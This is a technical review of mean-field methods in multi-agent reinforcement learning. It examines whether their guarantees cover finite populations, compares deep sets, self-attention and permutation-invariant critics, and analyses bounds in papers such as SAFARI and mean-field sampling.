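The expectation is over the path of the best policy, so the records only need to cover the situations that policy reaches. If the records are well spread, the bound is of order $H^2 d/\sqrt n$ for $n$ recorded trajectories, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ measures the complexity of the functions the algorithm can fit.

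Chen and colleagues define value functions for $m+1$ agents and then take the limit. They account for one difference between finite and infinite populations by bounding the error in the embedding that comes from recording the states of $m$ agents instead of the full distribution. But both values in the theorem are for the infinite population, so the theorem omits the outer brackets.

The number of observed agents is also a bigger issue than the main text implies. It describes the requirement on $m$ as mild, and the condition it states amounts to four agents at 95% confidence. However, the proof of the $1/\sqrt n$ rate in the supplementary material for *Pessimism Meets Invariance* assumes

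$$m \ge 32\,n^2\log(4H/\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The experiments used 500 trajectories of 50 steps. At 95% confidence, the condition then requires about 66 million observed agents. The step in question seems to need only $n$ in place of $n^2$, but that still gives about 133,000, and the experiments had between 15 and 100.

These experiments also used cooperative navigation. Chen and colleagues explain that all agents take the same action in their mean-field formulation, so they applied the most common choice to every agent when collecting data. Agents that all move the same way can shift their formation but can hardly spread out over the landmarks. In a test with 15 agents, the method that generated the data earned slightly less reward under this restriction than without it. SAFARI performed comparably to the restricted method at every population size. That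 is a good result for offline learning, but the comparison leaves out any reward lost to the restriction itself.

### How much of the criticism holds

The criticism is correct about both papers. Each sets up a finite problem, replaces it with a mean-field MDP and never returns to the original. Their bounds don't grow with the population because the mean-field MDP has no population size. However, Zhang and colleagues are wrong to describe both papers as offline, since mean-field PPO keeps sampling from its current policy.

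However, an algorithm is not necessarily flawed because its guarantee leaves out the approximation error. In the server example, records from ten real agents would show an average reward of −0.23 for coin tossing and 0.7 for the slow server. A learner that fits its values to those records would choose the slow server and avoid the loss of 9.3. A learner would choose the coins only if its data or model described an infinite population. Algorithms such as mean-field fitted Q-iteration can run on records from a real fleet, and the values they estimate then include finite-population effects.

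The theorems don't cover such records, because they assume that the observed agents are independent draws from an infinite population. Agents in a real fleet have influenced one another, so their states are correlated. A mean-field simulator could provide suitable data, but one doesn't always exist. Yardim and He note that most work on mean-field games assumes a known mean-field model, which may not be available for a real game with finitely many agents.

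### Why the proofs stop at the mean-field model

Sometimes the mean-field model is a reasonable stand-in for the original problem. If a central bank's decisions affect a billion people, $1/\sqrt N$ is about 0.00003. If the bank observes 10,000 of them, the sampling error in mean-field fitted Q-iteration is about 0.16 at its best rate, again ignoring constants. Unless the economy strongly amplifies small imbalances, as in the tipping games, the finite size of the population matters much less than the sampling error, though it would matter more for fifty taxis.

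Researchers working on mean-field games often take the same view. In *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, Brunnbauer, Lemmel and colleagues (2024) look for an equilibrium of the infinite-population game using only recorded data. To estimate the distribution that a new policy would produce, they give more weight to recorded transitions that the policy would make more often. They assume that the population affects rewards but not transitions, which rules out exponential error growth and would make a finite-population term comparatively easy to add.

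Another reason is that the learning gap can be studied separately. The three brackets are added together, so one paper can bound the learning gap and another the approximation error. This is sensible if readers know which part each paper bounds. *MF-OML* (2024), which learns equilibria of large symmetric games, states that its guarantee holds "up to mean-field approximation gaps" that vanish as the number of players grows. Combining the parts is still unfinished. In 2026, Carmona and Laurière listed relating a learned mean-field policy to the optimum of the finite problem as a broader objective. They added that such a comparison must account for the information that agents actually have in the finite system.

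The most technical obstacle is that the theorem of Gu and colleagues and its later variants require policies that change smoothly with the distribution. Mean-field fitted Q-iteration and SAFARI both output greedy policies, which can switch abruptly where two actions tie. When they do, no finite $L_\pi$ exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

Mean-field PPO has smoother policies, but they sharpen during training. It chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/\tau)$, and the temperature $\tau$ falls to order $1/\sqrt K$ by the last iteration. Suppose $\tau$ is exactly $1/\sqrt K$, and the difference between two actions' scores changes as fast as the distribution does. Then $L_\pi = 1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 after 100 iterations. Even if agents don't affect one another's transitions, the theorem then holds only if $\gamma < 1/6$, and after 10,000 iterations only if $\gamma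 < 1/51$. Training therefore shrinks the learning gap but also takes the policy outside the range in which we can bound the approximation error.

### Completing the guarantee

The following table compares the theorems by the brackets they cover.

| Work | Problem in the theorem | Difference between optima | Learning gap | Error of learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breaking the Curse of Many Agents* | Infinite population, one common action | Missing, but zero if the exact grouped problem is used | Bounded on average | Missing, but zero in the same case |
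| Li and colleagues (mean-field PPO) | Infinite population, shared map | Missing | Bounded on average | Missing |
| Chen and colleagues (SAFARI) | Infinite population, same action for all | Missing | Bounded for each start | Missing |
| *MF-OML* | Large symmetric game | Stated as a gap that vanishes with $N$ | Bounded | Part of the same gap |
| Gu and colleagues | Both models | Bounded for smooth policies | Outside the approximation theorem | Bounded for smooth policies |
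| Zhang and colleagues | Original problem | None, as there is one model | Bounded | None, as there is one model |

If the learned policy is smooth enough, adding the bound of Gu and colleagues twice completes the guarantee, as before. Greedy policies need another argument. An abrupt switch between two actions does little harm if their values are nearly equal, so it can be enough for the optimal value to vary smoothly.

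Let $V^*(\mu)$ be the optimal mean-field value of a distribution $\mu$. Suppose that rewards and transitions depend on the population only through the distribution of states, and that the planner observes this distribution at every step. If all agents follow decision rule $h$, the immediate reward is the same on average in both models. The next distribution is $\Phi(\mu,h)$ in the mean-field model and a random $M'$ centred on it in the original problem. The largest error from one step is therefore

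$$\varepsilon = \gamma \max_{\mu,h}\big|\mathbb{E}[V^*(M')] - V^*(\Phi(\mu,h))\big|.$$

Later steps add at most the same error, discounted, so the original value of the best mean-field policy is within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of $V^*$. The same holds for the best shared policy in the original problem. The suboptimality gap among shared policies is then at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

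with no condition on how sharply the policy responds.

In the taxi town, $V^*$ changes by at most 1.38 times the change in the central share, and the random part of that share has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt N)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap is at most $12.4/\sqrt N$ per taxi, or 0.39 for a thousand taxis. The theorem based on smooth policies gave no bound here. $V^*$ also has no kinks, so deviations in opposite directions nearly cancel, and the bound improves to $9/N$, or 0.009 for a thousand taxis. The tipping games don't benefit in this way, because their optimal value falls off too sharply around an even split.

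A learned policy adds one more term to the bound. If its decision rule at every distribution has an optimal mean-field Q-value within $\eta$ of the maximum, the bound becomes $(2\varepsilon+\eta)/(1-\gamma)$.

But this must hold at every distribution. The theorems for mean-field fitted Q-iteration and mean-field PPO bound averages over particular distributions, and SAFARI's penalties are small only where there are enough records. A finite population deviates from the infinite population's path and reaches distributions that the infinite population never reaches under the best mean-field policy. These theorems therefore transfer to the original problem only if the training data also covers the distributions around that path, over a wider range for smaller populations.

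The size of the dataset should also match the size of the approximation error. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) bounds both errors together. Its central agent looks at only $k$ of the other agents, which adds an error of $1/\sqrt k$ to each value update. Estimating the update from $m$ samples adds a statistical error of order $\sqrt{k/m}$. The paper sets $m$ in proportion to $k^2$, up to logarithms, which keeps the total below $2/\sqrt k$. Collecting more samples would reduce the total by at most half, because the error from looking at only $k$ agents would remain.

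## Does a distribution prevent reasoning about relations between agents?

Besides pointing out the missing approximation error, Zhang and colleagues argue that the mean-field approximation "fails to capture the complex interplay between the agents" because it describes the other agents only through a distribution of states or actions. If they are right, mean-field methods should be bad at relational reasoning, such as working out which taxi is nearest to a passenger.

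*Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) illustrates relational reasoning with an example from cooking. Garlic and vanilla are both good ingredients, but they clash, and noticing this requires considering them together. Similarly, the value of a taxi's position can depend on where the other taxis are.

The criticism could mean that a distribution omits the relations between agents, that mean-field models assume each agent has too little influence, or that the neural networks people apply to distributions are too simple. The evidence on each claim is quite different.

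### What a distribution contains

Zhang and colleagues test their methods on cooperative navigation, the landmark-covering task from the last section. If agent $i$ is at $x_i$ and landmark $j$ is at $y_j$, the shared reward is

$$r = -\sum_j \min_i \|y_j - x_i\|.$$

Each landmark contributes its distance to the nearest agent. Suppose the landmarks are at 0 and 10 on a straight road and the agents are at 1 and 7. The reward is $-(1+3) = -4$. The same calculation works if we know only that half of the agents are at 1 and half are at 7. As in the exact grouping from earlier, the distribution omits only the agents' names, and permutation-invariant values don't depend on names when $N$ is fixed.

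Agents that share one rule can divide the landmarks among themselves, as long as no two agents stand in the same place. Each agent computes the matching of agents to landmarks with the shortest total distance, and an agent at $x$ goes to the landmark matched with $x$.

Summaries coarser than the full distribution can prevent reasoning about relations between agents. The mean action in mean-field Q-learning doesn't record which neighbour did what, and a map divided into squares doesn't record the distance between two taxis in the same square. For a Q-function, the distribution also has to cover states and actions jointly. Agents' identities can matter too, as in a network where each agent has its own neighbours. Carmona and Laurière point out that networked methods can keep these identities, while their mean-field models can't.

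### When one agent matters a lot

Like the hospital bonus, cooperative navigation violates the Lipschitz assumption behind the mean-field error bounds. Suppose 30 agents stand on 30 landmarks that are at least 1 apart, and one agent moves a distance of 1 from its landmark. The distribution changes by at most 2/30, but the reward falls by 1. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at least $N/2$, which is 15 for 30 agents and 500 for 1,000 agents.

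Dividing the reward by the number of landmarks reduces the ratio to 1/2 in this formation, but not in all formations. If one agent stands near all the landmarks and the rest are far away, its departure still lowers the average reward by a fixed amount.

The infinite-population model can be badly misleading here. Suppose each agent goes to a landmark chosen at random. In an infinite population, every landmark gets a positive share of the agents, so all are covered. With $N$ agents and $N$ landmarks, the expected share of landmarks left empty is $(1-1/N)^N$, which is 30% for three agents, 36% for 30 and about 37% for any larger number. The gap between the finite and infinite models therefore doesn't shrink as agents and landmarks are added in equal numbers.

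But if there are still only three landmarks, the probability that 30 agents leave a given landmark empty is only about 5 in a million. The mean-field prediction is excellent in this case, even though the reward still isn't Lipschitz. The approximation fails when success depends on particular individuals, which isn't true of every task that involves relations between agents.

The matching rule has a similar difficulty. The distribution contains everything the rule needs, but when two matchings are equally short, a tiny movement by one agent can change where several others should go. The rule therefore has no finite $L_\pi$, and the smooth-policy theorems don't cover it.

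### Deep sets

Deep sets, the networks in mean-field PPO that pool a separate code for each agent, have the general form

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \rho\Big(\sum_{i=1}^N \phi(x_i)\Big),$$

where $\phi$ and $\rho$ are usually neural networks. Reordering the agents doesn't change the sum, so $f$ is permutation invariant. Since $\phi$ takes one agent at a time as input, any comparison between agents has to happen in $\rho$, after the individual codes have disappeared into the sum.

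Such comparisons are still possible. Let $\phi(x) = (x, x^2)$, and suppose two agents on a road are at 2 and 3. The sums are 5 and 13, and $\rho$ can recover the gap between the agents as $\sqrt{2 \times 13 - 5^2} = 1$. For any number of agents, the same two sums give the total squared gap over all pairs, because

$$\sum_{i<j}(x_i-x_j)^2 = N\sum_i x_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2.$$

Other relations need more sums. Wagstaff and colleagues prove that, when each agent's state is a single number, $N$ sums are necessary and sufficient to represent every continuous permutation-invariant function. Their example of a hard function sorts the agents by position, then alternately adds and subtracts the positions. With four agents, this equals the gap between the first and second plus the gap between the third and fourth, minus a constant. On this function, a deep set with three sums has the same worst-case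 error as a network that always outputs 0.

The minimum in the navigation reward is much easier to approximate. Wagstaff and colleagues use the logarithm of a sum of exponentials to approximate a maximum. The same idea gives the distance from one landmark to its nearest agent, where $d_i$ is the distance to agent $i$:

$$\min_i d_i \approx -\frac1a \log \sum_{i=1}^N e^{-a d_i}.$$

The error is at most $(\log N)/a$, so a deep set needs only one sum per landmark. For 30 agents and an error of 0.01, $a$ must be about 340. Standard 32-bit arithmetic then rounds an agent's code to zero if the agent is more than about 0.3 away from the landmark. If no agent is closer than that, the network can't compute the distance. So although a deep set can represent the function in principle, training one to find a usable version may be hard.

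A simple alternative is to take the largest code instead of the sum, which gives the minimum distance exactly when the codes are $-d_i$. *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024) explains the difference in terms of two ways to measure how far apart two formations are:

- Networks that average their codes can approximate functions that are uniformly continuous in the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance agents must move to turn one formation into the other.
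- Networks that take the maximum can approximate functions that are uniformly continuous in the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from an agent in either formation to the nearest agent in the other.

When one agent in a thousand moves a distance of 1, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.001, but the Hausdorff distance can be 1. A landmark's distance to its nearest agent never changes by more than the Hausdorff distance, so maximum pooling suits cooperative navigation. It is a poor choice for congestion because it gives the same result for ten taxis on one spot as for one taxi.

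When each agent is described by several numbers, the number of sums required remained uncertain for longer. An older construction used $\binom{N+D}{N}-1$ sums for $N$ agents with $D$ numbers each, or about $10^{17}$ when both are 30. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* that at most $N^4D^2$ are needed, or 729 million for the same example. That is still impractical, but the bound grows polynomially in $N$ and $D$. They also caution that $\rho$ may be very complicated.

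### Self-attention

A set transformer compares agents with one another before it pools them. In the simplest form of self-attention, each agent's new code is a weighted average of all the agents' vectors:

$$x_i \;\mapsto\; \sum_{j=1}^N w_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_i\cdot x_k}}.$$

The score $x_i \cdot x_j$ is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions, so agent $i$ gives more weight to agents that resemble it. In practice, the network learns separate transformations of the vectors for computing the scores and the average, so it can also learn other kinds of comparison. It then applies the same small network to every agent's code, repeats both steps for several layers and pools the results.

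With suitable transformations, the score can be minus the squared distance to a target. If three taxis are at distances of 1, 2 and 4 from a passenger, their scores are −1, −4 and −16, and their weights are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0. The weighted average distance is 1.05, close to the minimum of 1, while the plain average is 2.33. Tripling the scores brings the weighted average to 1.0001.

A deep set can compute the same weighted average for a single fixed passenger, because the average is one sum divided by another. Self-attention computes such an average with every agent as the target, which takes $N^2$ comparisons. Wagstaff and colleagues place deep sets and pairwise methods in one family, whose cost grows like $N^k$ when the network processes $k$ agents at a time. For a thousand agents, a deep set computes a thousand codes, while one layer of self-attention computes a million scores.

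However, self-attention does not need anything beyond the distribution. Dividing the top and bottom of the weighted average by $N$ turns both into averages over the population:

$$\sum_j w_{ij}x_j = \frac{\frac1N\sum_j e^{x_i\cdot x_j}x_j}{\frac1N\sum_k e^{x_i\cdot x_k}}.$$

An agent's new code therefore depends only on its own vector and the empirical distribution. The Q-network of Zhang and colleagues averages the agents' codes after the last layer, so its output depends only on the distribution. Replacing each of 30 agents with two identical copies would leave the output unchanged.

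The set transformer that Zhang and colleagues propose as a remedy is a function of the distribution, so a mean-field method could use the same network. Their criticism is better read as applying to the deep sets and kernel averages that mean-field methods often use.

### How much harder is it for deep sets?

Zhang and colleagues support their criticism with a theorem about how wide a deep set must be to imitate self-attention. Each agent has a vector of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. The target function applies the simple self-attention above, adds up all the agents' new codes and takes a weighted sum of the entries. The deep set uses networks with one hidden layer for both $\phi$ and $\rho$, with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If there are enough agents and the error must never exceed $\xi$, the deep set's width $W$ must be at least of order

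$$e^{cd}\,\xi^{-1/4}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. The width is the largest of three numbers, namely the two hidden layers' sizes and the number of sums.

The proof uses a single line through the space of inputs. All agents but one have the same vector $x$, and the exception has $1.1x$. Moving along the line scales all the vectors together, from 2/3 to 4/3 of their original length. The other agents' attention to the exception grows exponentially as the vectors lengthen, so the target function curves upwards. Its second derivative is at least a number $c_1$ that grows exponentially with $d$.

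A deep set of this kind is piecewise linear, with at most $8W^2$ straight pieces along the line. At least one piece must cover a fraction $1/(8W^2)$ of the line, and a straight piece that long misses the curve by at least $c_1/(256W^4)$. For the error to stay below $\xi$, the width must therefore satisfy

$$W \ge \Big(\frac{c_1}{256\,\xi}\Big)^{1/4}.$$

The constants in the proof give $c \approx 0.005$, so the exponential growth starts very slowly. The proof also needs the number of agents to be at least about $e^{0.08d}$, because otherwise the attention to the exception levels off and the curve flattens. For an error of $\xi = 0.01$, these formulas give the following:

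| Numbers per agent ($d$) | Minimum width | Agents the proof needs, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | 12 |
| 100 | 3 | 2,700 |
| 500 | 60 | 10¹⁷ |
| 1,000 | 1,165 | 10³⁴ |

The first row corresponds to a common version of cooperative navigation, in which each agent's observation has 26 numbers and its action has five. The theorem then requires a width of at least one, which every network has. The theorem is a valid asymptotic result, but it can't explain why a deep set would do badly on this task.

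The restriction to one hidden layer also matters. With a width of 100, the proof allows 80,000 straight pieces. The same calculation with six ReLU layers instead of two gives about $10^{14}$, so a deeper network of modest width might follow the curve easily. The exponential dependence is also on $d$, not the number of agents, and deep sets remain universal if they are large enough.

The theorem also differs from the algorithm in that its target function sums the agents' codes, while the Q-network averages them. Along the line used in the proof, this sum has a straight part proportional to $N$ and a curved part that comes from the one exceptional agent and doesn't grow with $N$. Averaging divides the curved part by $N$. Because the proof requires $N$ to be exponentially large in $d$, the proof gives no useful bound for the averaged version, though another proof might.

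Zweig and Bruna (2022), in *Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks*, compare deep sets with relational networks, which add up a function of each pair of agents. They prove that, for a certain target function, a relational network of polynomial size gives a good approximation with a single sum over pairs, while a deep set has a large error unless its number of sums is exponential in the smaller of $D$ and $\sqrt N$. This requirement holds however deep or wide $\phi$ and $\rho$ are.

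But their theorem applies only to complex inputs and analytic activation functions, which rules out ReLU. Wang and colleagues show that without the restriction on activations, a polynomial number of sums is enough. They still think the restricted result explains well why relational networks tend to do better with fewer sums in experiments. So pairwise comparison is probably easier to learn, even where deep sets could represent the same function.

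### Guarantees on the original problem

Zhang and colleagues also bound the suboptimality gap of two offline learning algorithms that apply set transformers to the original problem without using a mean-field model.

The model-free algorithm estimates Q-functions directly. For each candidate policy, it keeps every transformer that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation on the recorded data, and scores the policy by the lowest value any of them assigns to the starting state. It then chooses the policy with the highest score. This pessimism serves the same purpose as the penalties in SAFARI.

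With high probability, the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{C\,\tilde\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{V_{\max}\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{m\ell^2d^2\log(\cdot) + \log(\mathcal N_\Pi/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded transitions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and the transformer has $\ell$ layers and hidden width $m$. The first logarithm contains the network's size and parameter limits, but not $N$. (The theorem as printed has $\tilde\varepsilon$ outside the square root, but the proof puts it inside.) The other quantities come from the assumptions:

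- **Realisability.** For every candidate policy, some transformer must nearly satisfy the Bellman equation.
- **Bellman completeness.** Applying the Bellman equation to any transformer must give a function close to another transformer. The errors allowed here and under realisability add up to $\tilde\varepsilon$.
- **Coverage.** The data must include the situations that the best policy reaches. The coefficient $C$ compares how large a transformer's Bellman error can be in those situations with its error on the data.

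The number of agents, $N$, doesn't appear explicitly in the bound, so Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as independent of $N$. But $N$ can still affect the bound through the other quantities. In cooperative navigation, for instance, the reward is a sum over $N$ landmarks, so $V_{\max}$ grows with $N$ unless we divide the reward by the number of landmarks.

$\mathcal N_\Pi$ is the number of policies needed to approximate the whole policy class to within $1/n$, measured on joint actions. If all agents follow one rule, small errors in each agent's action probabilities can add up to an error $N$ times as large in the joint distribution. The approximation must then be $N$ times finer, which adds about $k\log N$ to $\log \mathcal N_\Pi$ for a rule with $k$ parameters. The increase is small, but the bound is no longer strictly independent of $N$.

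Coverage could be a much bigger problem. Suppose each recorded agent chose between two actions by coin toss, and the best policy always picks the first. The best joint action then has a probability of $2^{-N}$ in the data, or about one in a billion for 30 agents. $C$ is at most the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, here $2^N$. It may be far smaller, because the outputs of transformers with bounded parameters can't change arbitrarily sharply in response to rare joint actions. But Zhang and colleagues assume only that $C$ is finite and don't limit how it grows with $N$.

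The parameter limits are less of a concern. If all attention scores lie between −1 and 1, a single agent can receive at most 20% of the weight among 30 agents and 0.7% among a thousand. To give one agent half of the weight, the limit on the scores has to rise to 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for a thousand. The bound depends on the parameter limits only through their logarithm, so raising them enough to let the network single out one agent increases the bound very little.

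The bound is also loose for realistic amounts of data. For a two-layer transformer with hidden width 64, 31 numbers per agent, $\gamma = 0.95$ and 1.5 million transitions, the network's contribution to the second term alone is about $38V_{\max}$. This estimate ignores constants and assumes that $C = 1$ and that the parameter limits equal $V_{\max}$. No policy can lose more than $2V_{\max}$, so the bound becomes informative only with hundreds of millions of transitions.

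The model-based algorithm learns how the agents move instead. It assumes that the next joint state is a function of the current states and actions plus independent Gaussian noise, and fits a transformer to that function by least squares. It keeps all transformers that predict nearly the same transitions, evaluates each policy under the least favourable one and picks the best policy. The gap is at most of order

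$$\frac{V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C'\big[m\ell^2d^2\log(N\cdots) + \log(1/\delta)\big]}{n}}.$$

$N$ now appears inside a logarithm because the model has to predict every agent's next state, so the bound grows like $\sqrt{\log N}$. If the other factors in the logarithm multiply to $10^{10}$, going from 30 agents to 3,000 raises the bound by only about 8%. The extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ increases the bound more, multiplying it by 20 when $\gamma = 0.95$. This theorem also requires the true dynamics to be exactly a transformer within the parameter limits. $C'$ is a similar coverage coefficient for errors in the predicted transitions.

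Both theorems assume that the recorded transitions are independent. For the model-free algorithm, Zhang and colleagues extend the result to data from one continuous run of a fixed policy. The bound then gets worse if later states in the run take a long time to become nearly independent of the starting state.

### The navigation experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the model-free algorithm on cooperative navigation with 3, 6, 15 and 30 agents and an equal number of landmarks. They first trained a policy online, then used it to record 60,000 episodes of 25 steps each. The algorithm learned from these 1.5 million transitions with four kinds of Q-network: an ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP), a deep set, a graph convolutional network and a set transformer. All runs used a discount factor of 0.95, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 1,024.

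The four networks performed similarly with 3 agents. With 6, 15 and 30 agents, the set transformer earned clearly higher average rewards, and its advantage over the MLP and the deep set was larger with 30 agents than with 3. Zhang and colleagues report these results as learning curves. They attribute the advantage to better relational reasoning, as their width theorem would suggest.

The curves are good evidence that set transformers work better on this task, but the width theorem probably doesn't explain why, since it requires only a very small width at this input size. A more plausible reason is that deep sets are harder to train. Wagstaff and colleagues cite a similar suggestion that when a network pools single agents, $\rho$ has to learn all relational reasoning from scratch.

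The experiments also don't test mean-field methods, since none of the four versions uses a mean-field model. Both the deep set and the set transformer take the same unordered agents as input. Running one mean-field algorithm with each network would separate the effect of the network from the effect of assuming an infinite population.

An earlier study shows how much of the benefit comes from permutation invariance alone. Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2019), in *PIC*, introduced a permutation-invariant critic, a network that estimates values from all agents' observations and actions during training. They compared it with an MLP critic, and with an MLP critic that trained on randomly shuffled agents. The average rewards in cooperative navigation were as follows:

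| Agents | MLP | MLP with shuffling | Permutation-invariant critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −363 | −362 | −356 |
| 6 | −3,943 | −4,025 | −3,383 |
| 15 | −6,490 | −6,280 | −1,999 |
| 30 | −20,722 | −21,205 | −11,363 |
| 100 | −128,100 | −128,024 | −71,495 |
| 200 | −502,349 | −509,963 | −436,215 |

The difference with three agents is not statistically significant, but the other differences are. Shuffling hardly helps, so the MLP does not learn the symmetry well from examples. The MLP also gets much larger with more agents. With 100 agents, it has 413,000 parameters, compared with 46,000 for the permutation-invariant critic.

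The permutation-invariant critic doesn't use attention. In each layer, it combines an agent's own code with the others' codes, all with equal weight:

$$h_i \;\mapsto\; \sigma\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j\ne i} h_j W_{\text{other}} + h_i W_{\text{self}}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and the two matrices are learned. So each agent interacts only with an average of the others, much as in a mean-field model. After two such layers, the critic takes the maximum over agents, which suits a reward based on minimum distances. Averages and a maximum were enough for large gains on a task that Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate relational reasoning.

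Liu and colleagues also tried connecting each agent only to its nearest neighbours. With 15 agents, the best policies in navigation earned −2,162 with two neighbours, −2,059 with six and −1,977 with everyone. In a game where slow predators chase faster prey, the corresponding rewards were 3,014, 3,163 and 10,239. Six neighbours were therefore nearly sufficient in navigation, but in the predator game they earned less than a third of the reward from connecting everyone. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) limits each agent's critic to the $K$ agents closest to it, so it relies on a few neighbours being enough, as they nearly were in navigation.

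### Weighting the neighbours

Other researchers keep the mean action from mean-field Q-learning but give some neighbours more weight than others. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* chooses the weights by asking what the agent would do if everyone acted like one particular neighbour. For each neighbour $k$, the algorithm replaces the mean action with $k$'s action and measures how much the agent's policy changes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. If this effect is $T_k$, the neighbour's weight is

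$$w_k = \frac{T_k+\varepsilon}{\sum_j (T_j+\varepsilon)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ smooths the weights. A very large $\varepsilon$ gives back the ordinary mean.

Suppose three neighbours stay put and one attacks. The ordinary mean action is (0.75, 0.25). If the effect is 0.02 for staying and 0.5 for attacking, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the weighted mean is (0.15, 0.85), so the one attacker counts for more than the other three neighbours combined.

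However, a neighbour's action is the only thing about it that affects $T_k$, so two neighbours that take the same action get the same weight, wherever they are. In the earlier example of the stranded taxi, the weighted mean is the same whether A stops and B drives on or B stops and A drives on. The method gives more weight to rare or consequential actions, but it doesn't identify which neighbours took them.

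Causal weighting still improves results considerably. The paper trained four main methods in battles between two armies of 64 agents, then tested them against one another. The causal version beat a version with attention-based weights, which beat plain mean-field Q-learning, which beat independent learning. Random weights did worse than the plain mean, so uneven weighting is not enough by itself.

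The causal version also performed better with larger armies. After training with 64 agents a side, it won nearly all battles with 100 a side against mean-field Q-learning trained at that size. With 400 a side, it won 32% of battles against an opponent trained at that size. The attention version performed only slightly better than the plain mean with larger armies.

This is one of the more direct comparisons between attention and a plain mean, and attention has a modest advantage. Attention also needs more information, because it computes its weights from the other agents' observations, while the causal version needs only their actions. The paper suggests that attention gives nearby agents more weight because their observations are similar, whether or not those agents matter.

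*Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game* (2025) instead trains attention weights to predict the reward, then applies them to both the other agents' states and a mean-field summary of their actions. This favours agents that affect the reward over agents that merely look similar.

*Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) takes the opposite approach for games between two large teams. Its critic takes only the two teams' distributions as input, not individual states or actions, so each team needs just one critic. The paper justifies shared policies by showing that the incentive to deviate vanishes as both teams grow. This approach is sensible when no individual matters much, but it would be risky if a single agent were guarding the only gate.

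## Which methods scale and still give guarantees on the original problem?

A guarantee on the original problem has to bound a policy's return with the actual number of agents. The set-transformer algorithms of Zhang and colleagues do this by working directly on the original problem. Other methods still average over agents, but their theorems account for the finite population or their training data comes from the real agents.

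### Learning on a sample of the agents

Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study one global agent and $N$ interchangeable local agents, such as a charging van and a fleet of electric taxis. The van's next state depends on its own state and action. A taxi's next state depends on its own state and action and on the van's state. The shared reward is

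$$r(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{a}) = r_g(s_g,a_g) + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r_l(s_i,s_g,a_i),$$

so the taxis affect one another only through the van's decisions. The taxi town from earlier doesn't fit this setting, because there a central taxi's earnings depend directly on how many others are in the centre.

The algorithm learns with only $k$ of the local agents:

1. It picks $k$ local agents, ignores the rest and builds a Q-table for the global agent and these $k$. The table groups the local agents by state and action, unless an ungrouped table would be smaller.
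2. It updates every entry repeatedly with the Bellman equation, estimating the average over next states from $m$ simulated transitions.
3. To run the policy with all $N$ agents, the global agent draws a fresh sample of $k$ local agents at every step, looks up the best joint action for that sample and carries out its own part. Each local agent does the same with a sample made up of itself and $k-1$ others.

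If $\tilde r$ is the largest possible reward, the theorem states that with high probability the suboptimality gap is at most

$$\frac{\tilde r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda}{2}\Big(\frac1k-\frac1N+\frac{1}{Nk}\Big)} + \frac{4}{\sqrt k},$$

where $\Lambda$ grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem:

$$\Lambda = \ln\big(40\,|A_g||A_l||S_l|\,\tilde r\,k^{|A_l|+1/2}\big) + 2\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

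The bound is relative to the best policy for all $N$ agents, so there is no separate mean-field error to add. The bracket under the root is about $1/k$ when the sample is a small part of the population and nearly zero when $k = N$. The bound also doesn't require a condition like $\gamma S_P < 1$. An unrepresentative sample may send the van to the wrong district, but the taxis don't influence one another's movements, so the error can't spread through the population by itself.

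Suppose a system has 1,000 local agents with three states and two actions each, a global agent with two states and two actions, and rewards between 0 and 1.

| Agents sampled | Entries in the Q-table | Bound, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Bound, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48,048 | 4.5 | 92 |
| 100 | 2.2 billion | 1.6 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 0.14 | 0.5 |

No policy can lose more than 2 with $\gamma = 0.5$ or more than 10 with $\gamma = 0.9$, so the bound is informative only below those values. Increasing the sample from 10 to 100 agents makes the table about 46,000 times larger and cuts the bound to about a third. With 100 sampled agents, the bound gives a weak guarantee at $\gamma = 0.5$, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ it becomes informative only with a sample of about 580 of the 1,000 agents.

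Anand and colleagues emphasise the case where $k$ grows like $\log N$, which makes the learning time polylogarithmic in the population. But the gap then shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\log N}$, so going from a thousand agents to a million reduces it by about 30%.

### Two problems with the sampling theorem

One step of the proof bounds the distance between the sample's distribution and the population's using only the state-action pair with the largest error, but the distance adds up the errors of all pairs. If a million taxis are spread evenly over 10,000 street corners, a sample of 100 covers at most 100 corners. The total variation distance (half the sum of absolute differences) is then at least 0.99, but the proof's inequality gives an upper bound of about 0.13 at 95% confidence. With the six pairs in the table above, correcting this multiplies the first term of the theorem's bound by at most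 six. The correction doesn't change the rate in $k$, but the stated bound is too small for problems with many local states.

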